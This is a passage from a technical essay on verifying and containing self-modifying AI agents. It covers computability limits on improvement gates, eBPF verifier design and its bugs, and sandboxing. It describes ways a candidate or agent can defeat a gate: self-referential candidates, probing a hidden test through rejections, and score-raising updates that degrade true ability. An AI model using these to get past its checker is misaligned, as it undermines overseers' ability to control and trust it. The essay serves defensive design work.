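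How much of Dijkstra's argument applies to self-modifying agents therefore depends on who or what approves the changes. If people review them, all of it applies. If a proof checker checks them, the single entrance still helps but the layout doesn't matter. If another AI model reviews them, people have to trust its judgement, unless it also produces something they can check, such as a proof.

An agent's harness loop has the structure that Dijkstra wanted, and a reader can describe its progress with one coordinate, such as "step 31". But what the agent does in step 31 depends on the model's reply, so the step number is hardly more useful than Dijkstra's count of actions since the start. The loop resembles the one-loop translation of a flowchart, except that the model's reply, rather than *pc*, selects the next action. Limiting the actions that a reply can select might make such an agent more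 predictable, but banning jumps from the harness code would not.

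## What no automatic checker can decide about a self-rewriting agent

Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what algorithms can and cannot do, sets limits on how well an automatic gate can decide whether to accept an agent's proposed changes to itself. These limits matter because restricting what an agent can write into itself has drawbacks, and a developer might prefer to leave the agent's language unrestricted and build a better gate.

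### Rice's theorem

Some properties of a program depend on its text, such as whether it is longer than 500 lines. Others depend only on what the program computes, such as whether it returns an answer for every input. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether it has a given property of the second kind. The only exceptions are trivial properties, those that all programs have or none have.

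The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program computes squares. To find out whether some program A ever stops, they could write a new program that first runs A and then returns the square of its own input. The new program computes squares if A stops, and never returns anything if A doesn't. The checker's answer for the new program would settle whether A stops. This method would work for any A, which contradicts Turing's result. The same argument applies to any other non-trivial property of what a program computes.

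A similar argument covers effects such as using a network, which are not part of what a program computes. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved it. The program is short and easy to read, but certifying that it is safe would mean proving the conjecture.

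A gate that monitors a running program can catch a forbidden action but can't rule out a later one. Pérez-Acle proves that no other kind of checkable evidence can rule out later forbidden actions for every safe program. The requirement that a program eventually answers every request is even harder to check, because no procedure can confirm every program that meets it or every program that breaks it.

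### A candidate that runs the gate on itself

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a gate that decides whether a new version of an agent is better than the current one. It uses the simplest possible score, where a program gets 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and gets 0 otherwise. The current agent scores 0. The gate reads the current agent and a candidate, and always halts with a decision. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

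Their Theorem 1 is that no gate can be both. The proof constructs this candidate:

```
1  run the gate on the current agent and this program
2  if the gate accepts, output 0
3  if the gate rejects, output 1
```

The gate always stops, so it must either accept or reject the candidate. If it accepts, the candidate outputs 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is not sound. If it rejects, the candidate outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

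In line 1, the candidate needs access to its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that a programmer can always write such a program. This is easy for an agent whose source code is in a file it can open.

The proof of Theorem 1 works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is therefore close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add a recipe for constructing a candidate that is good if the checker rejects it and bad if the checker accepts it.

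An easier task is also impossible. Suppose a search procedure only has to return one improvement from a list whenever the list contains one, rather than judge every candidate. According to Theorem 2, no such procedure can always succeed, even if it can read the code of the program that generates the list. The generator can fill the list with copies of the current agent and add one candidate that runs the search procedure, outputs 0 if the procedure picks it, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the procedure picks that candidate, it has picked something no better than the current agent, and if it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement.

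Three changes to the gate might seem to help:

- **Randomness.** Suppose the gate flips coins and is right about each candidate with a probability of at least two thirds. Someone could then work through every possible sequence of flips and adopt the more probable decision. That would be a gate without randomness that is always right, which Theorem 1 rules out.
- **Secrecy.** An agent that can't see the gate's code can't copy it into a candidate. But the candidate that defeats the gate still exists, so the gate still isn't both sound and complete. Secrecy protects against a particular agent for as long as the agent can't predict the gate's decisions.
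- **Memory.** A gate that remembers earlier candidates may decide differently each time. At any given moment, though, its memory has some definite content, and with that content it is an ordinary gate that some candidate defeats.

The theorems assume that the gate is an algorithm, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a person. This isn't evidence that a person would do better.

### Proposals that adapt to the gate

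An agent is unlikely to submit the three-line program above, but its proposals may come to depend on the gate in less direct ways. Moser and colleagues list three: the agent may be able to query the gate about a draft, learn from earlier acceptances and rejections, or read the gate's comments and scores. Xu's agent gets the second kind of information from the notes it keeps on its past edits. Developers could block all three routes by generating proposals without any feedback, but then the agent couldn't learn from its mistakes.

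Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, shows with an example that an agent can learn about a hidden test from rejections alone. Suppose a tester secretly picks one of 100 tasks at random, and an agent has 100 candidates, each of which can do exactly one task, and no two the same one. A candidate chosen in advance has a 1% chance of passing. But an agent that submits all its candidates one by one is certain to get one accepted, although the tester never reveals the task. After 90 rejections, the next candidate has a 10% chance.

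The remedy is to draw new tests after the agent has settled on each candidate. If the chance of a wrong acceptance is then at most 0.1% for each decision, whatever happened before it, the chance of any wrong acceptance in 50 decisions is at most 5%. The 50 decisions include rejections, since each of those could also have been a mistake. The calculation covers only bad luck in the choice of tests. Lu notes that if the tests measure the wrong thing, running more of them only strengthens a false conclusion.

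### What a time limit restores

Moser and colleagues' Theorem 3 shows that a guarantee is possible if the developer sets limits in advance. The gate examines a fixed number of proposals, allows a fixed time for generating each, and runs each for at most *T* steps. It returns the first proposal that scores higher than the current agent within those *T* steps. This procedure always stops, returns only proposals that improve the time-limited score, and always finds an improvement if the list contains one. A computer-checked Lean proof covers all three theorems.

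The gate now gives the correct verdict on the candidate that runs the gate on itself. Suppose *T* is 1,000. The gate may spend 1,000 steps on each proposal, so a complete run of the gate takes more than 1,000 steps. The candidate has to complete such a run before it can output anything, so it runs out of time and scores 0. The gate correctly rejects it as no improvement in the time-limited score. Without the limit, the candidate would finish running the gate, get a rejection, and output 1. It is therefore an improvement by the original score, and the gate has missed it.

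A time limit makes a question about a program's behavior answerable, but not quick to answer. Pérez-Acle considers checkers that read a program and determine whether it will do something forbidden in its first *T* steps. A program can run such a checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any checker that finishes well before the limit is wrong about that program. A checker that is always right must spend roughly *T* steps on some programs, about as long as it would take to run them in isolation and observe the result. To be faster without making errors, a checker must sometimes return no verdict.

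For the same reason, the finite memory of real computers is little help. A computer with *m* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> states, so in principle a checker could run any program until a state repeats. With only 100 bits, that could take about 10<sup>30</sup> steps.

### Better scores, worse agents

The guarantee in Theorem 3 covers only a single update and only the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues show in their Proposition 2 that each update in a series can raise that score while making the agent worse. Their construction has 2*k* tasks and *k* updates, and the table shows it for *k* = 3. A slow answer is one that is correct but arrives after the time limit.

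| Version | Quick correct answers | Slow correct answers | Wrong answers | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow answer and replaces another with a wrong one. The gate detects the gain but not the loss, because it stops waiting before it can check that the slow answers were correct. Every update meets the gate's standard, yet by the last one the agent can do only three of the six tasks it could originally do.

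An agent could drift in this way without trying to deceive the gate or referring to it, just by learning to give up early on hard tasks so that it can finish easy ones before the benchmark's time limit. Occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit would reveal the loss, if the limit is long enough for the slow answers. It is an open question how fast such drift could grow if the agent adapted to the schedule of longer evaluations.

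### Does general intelligence rule out certification?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. By his definition, an AGI can compute anything computable and modify itself in open-ended ways. His "Expressivity Invariant" holds that no algorithm can certify a system this expressive, or any system capable of checking it. If he is right, restricting an agent's expressiveness can make it analyzable only by making it less than general.

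Gumbau Mezquita's main argument about self-modification treats it as a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets a few technical conditions, Rice's theorem again implies that no algorithm can determine for every program whether applying the rule would change it from safe to unsafe or the reverse. He infers that an algorithm can certify a system's lasting safety only once the system has stopped changing what it computes.

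The theorem is correct, but this conclusion does not follow from it. Suppose that "safe" means "always returns an answer", and that each new version of a program works out what the old version would have answered. If that answer is even, the new version adds 2 and returns the result. If it is odd, the new version runs forever. This rule meets the theorem's conditions because it makes some safe programs unsafe, such as one that always answers 1. But if the first version always answers 0, later versions answer 2, then 4, then 6. The program never stops changing, yet a one-line proof shows that every version returns an answer: 0 is even, and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number.

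Undecidability means that no single procedure can correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe. We can still prove that a particular program is safe, as Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. Such a proof usually relies on an invariant, a property that holds at the start, stays true after every step, and rules out a violation. Here the invariant is that the answer is even. It covers endless versions without anyone checking each one. Some safe programs have no such proof, and when one exists, its value still depends on whether its definition of safety is adequate and whether its model of the program matches the system in use.

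A program that counts in twos is obviously not general, so a better test is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for a general-purpose language with no instruction that reaches a network. Leaving out that instruction removes an effect, but programs in the language can still compute every computable function and freely rewrite themselves in it. As long as they can't alter or bypass the interpreter, none of them will ever use the network. Because every program in the language has the property "never uses the network", the property is trivial there, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to trivial properties.

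Gumbau Mezquita's theorems concern properties of the function a program computes, so they don't strictly cover this case. Yet many guarantees people want from an agent are about effects, such as which files it can delete or where it can send data. Whether programs in this language give correct answers is still undecidable. Expressiveness therefore rules out a general checker for some properties but not others.

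Someone can verify that the interpreter has no network instruction without understanding any of the programs it runs. This also casts doubt on his claim that an adequate checker must be as expressive as the system it checks, from which he concludes that having one AGI supervise another only moves the problem up a level.

Gumbau Mezquita says his theorem may no longer apply if a system can modify itself only through a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. The transfer argument's fourth premise depends on whether that loss is large, which his argument leaves open.

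Gumbau Mezquita also rejects an earlier, more optimistic view. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that alignment, meaning that a system does what its designers intend, is undecidable only for an arbitrary AI. Developers can construct infinitely many systems with a desired property by starting with components they have proved to have it and combining them only in ways that preserve it. One design in the paper passes every output through a judge program and replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. Gumbau Mezquita objects that certifying safety for every possible finite machine is still undecidable, and that checking even one can take an impractical amount of time. But a developer only needs to certify the machines that will actually run, and the filter works without any exhaustive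 check. The filter is only as reliable as its judge, however, and Melo and colleagues concede that writing a program that recognises every unacceptable output is the main practical difficulty.

### Accepting only programs written to be checkable

Developers can avoid all these impossibility results by giving up completeness. They can use a sound gate that accepts only changes written in a form it can check, and make the agent responsible for writing its changes in that form. Pérez-Acle describes the aim as a checkable list that includes every program the gate must allow and none that it must refuse. The list can include or omit any other program.

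Any sound gate that works by checking certificates will reject some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write one. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and does something forbidden if it finds one. A sound gate can never certify this program, so the search fails and the program does no harm. This program isn't useful, though, and the theorem doesn't show that a gate must reject anything useful. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that difficult cases were rare and came mostly from deliberate construction. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that learns from rejections doesn't produce random programs. Moser and colleagues point out that gates requiring a proof with every change also miss infinitely many real improvements.

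A restricted language can also make checking much faster. Lu's example is circuits made only of XOR gates, which output "true" when exactly one of their two inputs is true. The output of such a circuit depends only on whether an odd number of inputs from some fixed set are true. To test whether two circuits with 100 inputs always agree, a checker can work out this set for each circuit and compare the two sets, which takes at most 100 comparisons, instead of trying all 2<sup>100</sup> input combinations. If the circuits also contain AND gates, this shortcut fails, and no known method is fast in every case. Unlike removing the network instruction, allowing only XOR gates reduces the set of functions the language can express, because no combination of XOR gates can compute AND.

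Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, finds a similar contrast using statistics instead of computability. He studies gates that accept or reject changes to an agent's weights. A classifier, which estimates from measured features whether a change is safe, makes mistakes because safe and unsafe changes can look alike. To keep the total risk bounded over an endless series of changes, it must become ever stricter. If the permitted risk falls as a power of the number of changes, the classifier eventually accepts almost no improvements. In one worked example, a classifier allowed to accept on average at most one in a million unsafe changes accepts only about 87 in a million safe ones.

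A sound verifier accepts only changes it can prove safe, so it adds no risk and can keep running indefinitely. In the same comparison, Scrivens credits it with about 500,000 accepted changes, but he assumes it can prove the safety of half of the safe changes. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the verifier accepted about 35% of safe changes, and its guarantee relied on an estimate of how sharply the model's behaviour responds to changes in its weights. Scrivens also counts accepted changes without considering how much each one improves the system.

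According to Lu, a sound gate can keep working as the agent changes only if every version passes through the same admission check and interpreter, with the same limits on size and running time. Checking a later version's work then never becomes a harder kind of problem than checking the first version's. But someone still has to prove that every version the check can admit is sound, and Lu warns that "a syntax check alone does not establish it".

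He also distinguishes two reasons an agent might solve more tasks after an update. It may have become better at finding solutions it was already allowed to use, or it may have gained permission to use new ones. His experiment uses small programs with eight true-or-false inputs and seven logic gates arranged in a tree, with four at the bottom, two in the middle and one at the top. Each gate can be AND, OR or XOR, and all start as AND. A search program has to change the gates until the tree produces a required set of outputs.

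The search program could reach 81 different targets when it could change only the four bottom gates, and 2,187 when it could change all seven. For these 2,187 targets, blind search needed an average of 1,094 calls to the checker to find a solution, while a search that learned from the checker's counterexamples needed about 10. The second search did not make any new targets reachable, and no search could have. For example, Lu proves that no program can produce the target "true if the first four inputs are all true or the last four are all true" while the top gate remains AND, however the agent sets the other gates.

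## Languages made weaker so that programs can be checked

A sound gate wrongly rejects some changes, and how many depends partly on the language the agent writes them in. If the language is weak enough, a checker can answer questions about every program in it that no checker can answer for every program in a stronger language.

### Four kinds of language

The table runs from the weakest kind of language to the strongest. A checker can also answer each question for the languages higher up.

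| Kind of language | What it gives up | A question a checker can always answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state machines | Memory that can grow | Do these two programs always respond in the same way? |
| Bounded loops only | Loops with no limit set before they start | How fast can the running time grow with the input? |
| Total languages | Programs that run forever | What will this program return for this input? |
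| General-purpose languages | Nothing | What will this program have done after 1,000 steps? |

A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each input. To compare two machines, a checker lists every pair of states that they can reach together and looks for a pair in which the two states respond differently. Two machines with 1,000 states each have at most a million pairs, but machines with more memory can have too many pairs to check.

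In a language with only bounded loops, a program can repeat a step *n* times but cannot repeat it until something happens. Every program stops, and how deeply its loops are nested limits how fast its running time can grow. Even for these programs, it is undecidable whether two of them always give the same answer. The limit on running time can also be very high. Ten nested loops of 100 passes each make 10<sup>20</sup> passes, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion passes a second.

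Total languages are more flexible but still guarantee that every program halts. A function may call itself if the compiler can confirm that each call works on something smaller, such as a shorter list, or if the programmer proves that the calls must end. The proof checker Coq uses such a language. It can express the Ackermann function, which no language with only bounded loops can. This function grows so fast that its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. A program that reached this value by adding 1 at a time would halt in theory, but would take too long to finish in practice.

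No total language of this kind can express its own interpreter. Suppose a program in the language could compute run(*p*, *n*), the result of program number *p* on input *n*. Then another program could take *n* and return run(*n*, *n*) + 1. If this program is number 500, its result on input 500 must be one more than itself, which is impossible. In a general-purpose language there is no contradiction, because the program never finishes on that input. An agent that writes all its changes in a total language therefore needs something outside that language to run them.

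### How the eBPF verifier works

eBPF is a restricted language for programs that run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Administrators use it to filter network traffic and measure performance, among other things. They usually write in C or Rust, and a compiler translates the program into bytecode. A mistake inside the kernel can crash the whole computer, so the kernel first runs a verifier, which rejects any program that it cannot establish to be safe. Here "safe" mainly means that the program halts, stays within the memory it may use, and releases whatever it has locked.

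eBPF developed from a packet filter that checked every access to a packet as it happened. According to Yu's *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier* (2026), Linux 3.18 replaced these checks in 2014 with a single check when the program is loaded. A program that passes needs no slow checks while it runs, so it can run at full speed, according to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*.

The verifier simulates the program one instruction at a time. For each register, it records whether the value is a number or an address and, for a number, the smallest and largest values it could have. At a branch, the verifier splits the record in two. If a register holds a number from 10 to 30 and the program tests whether it is greater than 20, the verifier follows one path with the range 21 to 30 and the other with 10 to 20. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* also describes a shortcut called pruning.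 When a path reaches an instruction that the verifier has already checked, and the earlier check covered every value now possible, the verifier skips the rest of that path.

This short program, adapted from one of Yu's examples, fails the check:

```
1  len = a number from a shared table
2  copy len bytes into an 8-byte buffer
```

After line 1, the range of len is 0 to 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, so line 2 might write far beyond the buffer. Perhaps the table only ever contains numbers from 1 to 8, but nothing in the program guarantees it. Two tests repair the program:

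```
1  len = a number from a shared table
2  if len > 8, stop
3  if len < 1, stop
4  copy len bytes into an 8-byte buffer
```

| After line | Range on the path that stops | Range on the path that continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 0 to 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 | 0 to 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 to 8 |

Only numbers from 1 to 8 can reach line 4, so the copy always fits and the verifier accepts the program.

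Early verifiers would also have rejected the repaired program, even though it was safe, because their analysis was less precise. Linux 3.18 required the length to be a constant. Version 4.9 added range tracking, and version 4.11 allowed a length that varies within a known range.

### Errors in the verifier

The range tracking in version 4.9 had a bug. The same 64 bits can represent a negative number when read as signed, or a large positive number when read as unsigned. For example, the bits for −8 also represent 18,446,744,073,709,551,608. The verifier stored only one range per register, with a signed minimum and an unsigned maximum.

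Yu shows a program that exploits this. It takes an unknown number and stops if the number, read as unsigned, is greater than the largest possible unsigned number. That never happens, but after this test the verifier treated the number as at least 0. The program then stops if the number, read as signed, is greater than 1. The verifier therefore treated the number as 0 or 1 and let the program use it as a position in memory. But −8 passes both tests, so the program could write outside the memory it was allowed to use. Version 4.14 tracked signed and unsigned ranges separately and rejected the program.

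The eBPF verifier is sound only if its own code is correct, so that code must be trusted. The kernel's JIT compiler and the roughly 200 helper functions through which eBPF programs use the kernel must be trusted too. Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) argued that a program that passes the verifier can still break all of its guarantees by calling these functions. The ePass developers, whose project adds run-time checks to eBPF, write on the eBPF Foundation's website that the verifier is sometimes too restrictive and sometimes misses unsafe patterns.

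Errors like these affected who may use eBPF. *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Linux and its major distributions have moved away from letting ordinary users load eBPF programs, partly because people keep finding holes in the verifier and partly because static analysis cannot easily detect attacks that exploit the processor's design. In practice, the verifier now protects the kernel from the mistakes of trusted administrators rather than from attackers.

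### Rewriting correct programs

When the verifier rejects a safe program, a programmer has to rewrite it. Jia, Qin and colleagues searched the histories of popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes that programmers had made to get past the verifier, even though the original program was safe in every case.

The most common remedy, used 27 times, was to break up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. In 22 cases, programmers had to get the compiler to produce bytecode that the verifier would accept. In a networking program called Cilium, for example, the compiler had copied an address with a 32-bit instruction, and the verifier then treated the address as an ordinary number. Cilium's programmers wrote that step in assembly language so that the compiler would not change it. Nine changes worked around bugs in the verifier. The researchers searched specifically for trouble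 with the verifier, so their counts illustrate the kinds of trouble that occur but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

BMC speeds up Memcached, a widely used store for temporary data, by answering requests inside the kernel. Its design called for two programs, but its developers had to split them into seven because the verifier limits how much it will examine in each program. They connected the seven with tail calls. eBPF Docs describe a tail call as "basically a goto to another program". A restriction meant to make programs checkable thus pushed programmers back toward a kind of GOTO and made them pass intermediate results through shared tables.

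The verifier's error messages often don't help. eBPF'26's *Schedule* (2026), the programme of a research workshop, summarises a study in which Zheng and colleagues reproduced 235 rejections. In 47% of them, the only explanation was a general code for "invalid argument". Given the verifier's raw log, language models repaired 0 to 37% of 75 rejected programs at the first attempt, depending on the model. A tool that located where the program had lost the required proof raised the success rate by 11 to 21 percentage points. An agent that writes changes to itself in a language like eBPF would have to make the same kind of repair after each rejection.

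### How the limits loosened

Linux developers have relaxed the restrictions on eBPF repeatedly. eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* traces the changes to loops.

| Linux version | Rule |
|---|---|
| Before 5.2 | At most 4,096 instructions per program, of which the verifier examines about 128,000 in total, counting repeats. No loops. |
| 5.2 (2019) | Both limits rise to 1 million |
| 5.3 (2019) | Loops allowed if the verifier can establish that they end |
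| 5.13 (2021) | A helper function can run a piece of code once for each entry in a table |
| 5.17 (2022) | A helper function can repeat a piece of code up to about 8 million times |
| 6.4 (2023) | Programs can use iterators, which the verifier can check without simulating every pass |

Before Linux 5.3, programmers had the compiler repeat a loop's body in the program once for every pass. The eBPF verifier in 5.3 accepts the loop itself but still simulates each pass, and it can examine at most a million instructions. A loop of 100 passes over 20 instructions uses at least 2,000 of them. A loop over every byte of a network packet could take 65,535 passes, which at 20 instructions each would exceed the limit. eBPF Docs suggests looking at only the first 100 bytes, which the verifier accepts, but the program then ignores the rest of the packet.

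The helper function in 5.17 removes this problem by counting the passes itself. The verifier checks the repeated code and relies on the kernel to end the loop in time. The kernel similarly guarantees that an iterator will run out, and the verifier stops once another pass would add nothing new to its record. The record then describes every later pass, as an invariant does. *bpf: Introduce may_goto instruction* describes a later change, a hidden counter that can end a loop while the program is running.

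Some of these changes to eBPF improved the verifier's analysis, so it could accept more programs while still checking everything before they ran. Others supported loops that programmers wanted but the verifier could not analyse without too much computation, so the developers relied on trusted kernel code or a run-time check for part of the safety guarantee. Raising the limit to a million instructions only let the verifier spend more time on a program. None of these changes deliberately made eBPF unsafe, but new analysis and helper functions add code that may contain mistakes.

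A restriction is also hard to restore once it has been relaxed. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* says that future versions will accept every program that earlier versions accepted. Version 4.14 had to break this rule when it rejected the program with −8. Better analysis can also break it unintentionally. *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) tests a method that works out how each register changes from one pass of a loop to the next. With this method, the verifier visits a simple loop that counts to 1,000 only twice, instead of 1,000 times. The test covered 6,705 programs, 382 of which took the existing verifier more than 10,000 instructions to check. The new method cut the work by more than half for 89 of these 382. But it rejected 38 programs that the existing verifier had accepted.

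Demand for features has continued. *BPF* (Song, October 2026) presents work on exceptions and on passing larger values between functions, both partly to help Rust programmers.

According to *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023), programs from users without special privileges are still held to the original limit of 4,096 instructions. Linux developers relaxed the limit only for users who were already trusted with the machine.

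Programmers have also found ways to run more kinds of programs under the existing rules. Zingerman's work aims to make ordinary loops easier to check, whereas *DOOM in the kernel, or fibers in eBPF* (ayles, 2026) describes a compiler that rearranges ordinary C, C++ or Rust code into a form that the standard verifier accepts. With it, the game DOOM, the database SQLite and the standard Python interpreter can all run inside an unmodified kernel. The verifier's guarantees about memory and halting still apply to the interpreter, but someone who wants to know what a Python program will do learns almost nothing from the interpreter's verified bytecode.

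### Rex: checking less in advance

Jia, Qin and colleagues built Rex, which does not use the kernel's verifier. Programmers write in a safe subset of Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors. The subset excludes the features that let programmers bypass these checks, and a few others, such as those that could prevent a program from releasing a lock.

Rex makes other checks while the program runs. It stops a program that reads beyond the end of an array or uses too much stack. A timer stops any program that takes too long, and Rex then releases the resources the program held. Both Rex and the eBPF verifier protect the kernel from endless loops, but Rex gives the user a weaker guarantee because it may stop a program halfway, whereas the verifier establishes in advance that the program will finish. When a program fails in this way, Rex also removes it from the kernel, along with any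 others that share its tables.

These checks added little overhead in the main test. The researchers rewrote BMC for Rex in 326 lines of Rust, while the original's seven eBPF programs took 513 lines of C. On eight processor cores, the new version handled 1.98 million requests per second, compared with 1.92 million for the original and 365,000 for ordinary Memcached. Some individual operations were slower. For example, acquiring and releasing a lock took 183 nanoseconds instead of 130.

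However, Rex requires trusting more code than eBPF does, because the kernel's safety now depends on the Rust compiler, which is bigger than the eBPF verifier. Jia and colleagues consider this acceptable because Rex, like eBPF in practice, is meant to prevent mistakes rather than attacks. They also recommend keeping eBPF for small programs, which rarely run into the verifier's limits.

### A language for changes to an agent

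An agent's developer could keep the main loop of the harness fixed and let the agent write only the code for a single step, in a total language. The loop could run as long as needed, and every step would be certain to finish. Some useful changes, such as cutting long command outputs short as Xu's agent did, would need only a simple bounded loop. A change that starts other agents or adds a new way of running code would be possible only if the developer had supplied an operation for it. The developer would also need a time limit, since a total program can take impractically long to finish.

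The experience with eBPF suggests designing the language and its checker together. *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!* (Solleza, Adam and colleagues, 2025) proposes small, task-specific languages in which every valid program compiles to eBPF code that passes the verifier, and shows that three existing languages are compatible with this aim. Such a language would save an agent from having to rewrite good changes that the checker rejects. It would also give the agent fewer rejections from which to learn the checker's weaknesses. This matters because an agent that keeps trying variations until one passes may find a bug like the one in version 4.9, even if it isn't looking for one. The eBPF verifier's record against mistakes by trusted programmers is therefore only limited evidence of how well a similar checker would contain an agent.

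The agent would also create pressure to loosen the language's restrictions. Each time the checker rejected a change that would have raised the agent's score, the developers would have a good reason to add a feature, and an agent could produce such cases much faster than kernel programmers do. The developers could require that every new feature come with an analysis that covers it or a run-time check that enforces the same limit. They would also have to prevent the agent from deciding which features to add or changing the checker's code.

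eBPF is an encouraging but unusual example for the transfer argument's fourth premise, that developers can enforce a restriction without finding it too burdensome. Programmers have put up with its verifier for more than a decade because it lets them run code inside the kernel at full speed with much less risk of a crash. Developers who can let an agent write ordinary Python on an isolated machine have less reason to accept a weaker language.

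## Sandboxed execution

Sandboxing limits what a program can affect, even if nobody understands the program. If a developer runs an agent on a separate computer with no network connection and no important files, the agent can't delete the company's database, whatever code it writes. The agent can use ordinary Python and modify itself without a checker having to reject any of the changes.

Developers can get a similar effect on a shared computer by running a program in its own process, which the operating system gives separate memory, or in a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer. According to Tan (2017), in *Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation*, programs run at full speed inside either one, but switching between the sandboxed program and the rest of the system is slow. The delay matters little for an agent that waits several seconds for each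 reply from its model, but it would noticeably slow a browser plug-in that constantly exchanges data with the browser. Software fault isolation, a technique for programs like the plug-in, puts the sandbox into the program's own instructions, so it shows in detail how a computer can confine code that nobody has read.

### Software fault isolation

*Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) presents a way for large programs such as databases to run add-ons from other companies without letting a faulty add-on damage the rest of the program. The add-on runs in the same process as the main program but has one region of memory for its code and another for its data. Before it runs, a tool rewrites it so that it cannot write or jump outside those regions.

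In an example from Tan, the data region consists of the addresses from 12340000 to 1234FFFF. These are hexadecimal numbers, whose digits run from 0 to 9 and then from A to F. Every address in the region starts with 1234, and no address outside it does. Before each write that might go astray, the tool inserts two instructions that replace the first four digits of the address. If the program tries to write to 56781A2C, they change the address as follows:

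```
address the program calculated    5678 1A2C
clear the first four digits       0000 1A2C
set them to 1234                  1234 1A2C
```

This is called masking. An address that is already in the region stays the same, so masking doesn't affect a program that works correctly. A faulty program may overwrite its own data, but nothing else. Masking doesn't report the fault, so Wahbe and colleagues also describe a version that compares the first digits with 1234 and stops the program if they differ. This helps with debugging but takes four instructions instead of two.

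A program could bypass masking by jumping straight to the write and skipping the two instructions before it. Wahbe and colleagues guarded against this by reserving a register for masked addresses. Every risky write uses this register, and only the inserted instructions can change it. If a program skips the masking, it therefore writes to an older masked address, which is still in the region.

Later systems restrict the jumps instead. They divide the code into chunks of, for example, 16 bytes, and keep each risky instruction in the same chunk as its masking. When the program calculates a jump's destination as it runs, added masking sets the last hexadecimal digit of the address to 0, so the jump always lands at the start of a chunk. The tool fills any space left in a chunk with instructions that do nothing. This padding and the other inserted instructions made programs about 60% larger in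 one version of Native Client, Google's sandbox for the Chrome browser.

A program confined in this way can calculate but can't open a file or use a network on its own. To do either, it has to jump to trusted code at one of a few permitted addresses outside its regions. If the program requests to open a file, the trusted code checks whether this is allowed and, if so, passes the request to the operating system.

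The tool that rewrites the program may contain mistakes, so most systems add a separate verifier that checks the rewritten program. The rewriting tool is then no longer part of the trusted base, the components whose failure would void the guarantee. In Native Client, the tool was a modified compiler, assembler and linker, while the first verifier had about 600 lines of code. Participants in a Google contest still found bugs in that verifier. Researchers have since proved some verifiers of this kind correct.

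The verifier is sound but not complete, since it also rejects harmless programs that lack the masking instructions. Unlike the eBPF verifier, it comes with a tool that can add the missing instructions, so programmers rarely have to redesign a program to get it accepted. The added instructions slow programs down, by an average of 4% when Wahbe and colleagues masked only writes and jumps. Masking reads as well raised the slowdown to 22%, according to Tan. Many systems therefore left reads unmasked, which protects the rest of the process from damage but doesn't keep its data secret.

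### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a present-day form of the same idea. Engineers from the four major browser vendors designed it together (Haas, Rossberg and colleagues, 2017, *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly*). WebAssembly programs are bytecode, which each browser checks and then translates for the processor it is running on, whereas Native Client programs ran only in Chrome and were made of instructions for one type of processor.

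The program's data is in a single block of memory, separate from its code and from the list of return addresses. If the program tries to read or write beyond the end of this block, it stops. The program has no instructions for opening files or using a network, and can interact with anything outside itself only by calling functions the browser or other host supplies. If the host supplies none, the program can't affect anything beyond its own data, although it may still run forever.

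WebAssembly also has no GOTO. Its jumps, known as branches, don't name a position in the program. Instead, they give the number of a surrounding block or loop, counting outwards from 0. The main loop of the room-counting program would look like this, with ordinary words in place of bytecode:

```
block
    loop
        wait for the bell
        if it is closing time, branch 1
        let one person in
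        n = n + 1
        branch 0
    end
end
lock the door
```

Directly inside a loop that is itself inside a block, "branch 0" restarts the loop and "branch 1" jumps to the end of the block. A branch can refer only to something that surrounds it, so no branch can enter the middle of a loop from outside, and no loop can have two entrances. Compilers have to restructure any program that contains such a loop, but Haas and colleagues found that these loops are rare and that a simple method can remove them.

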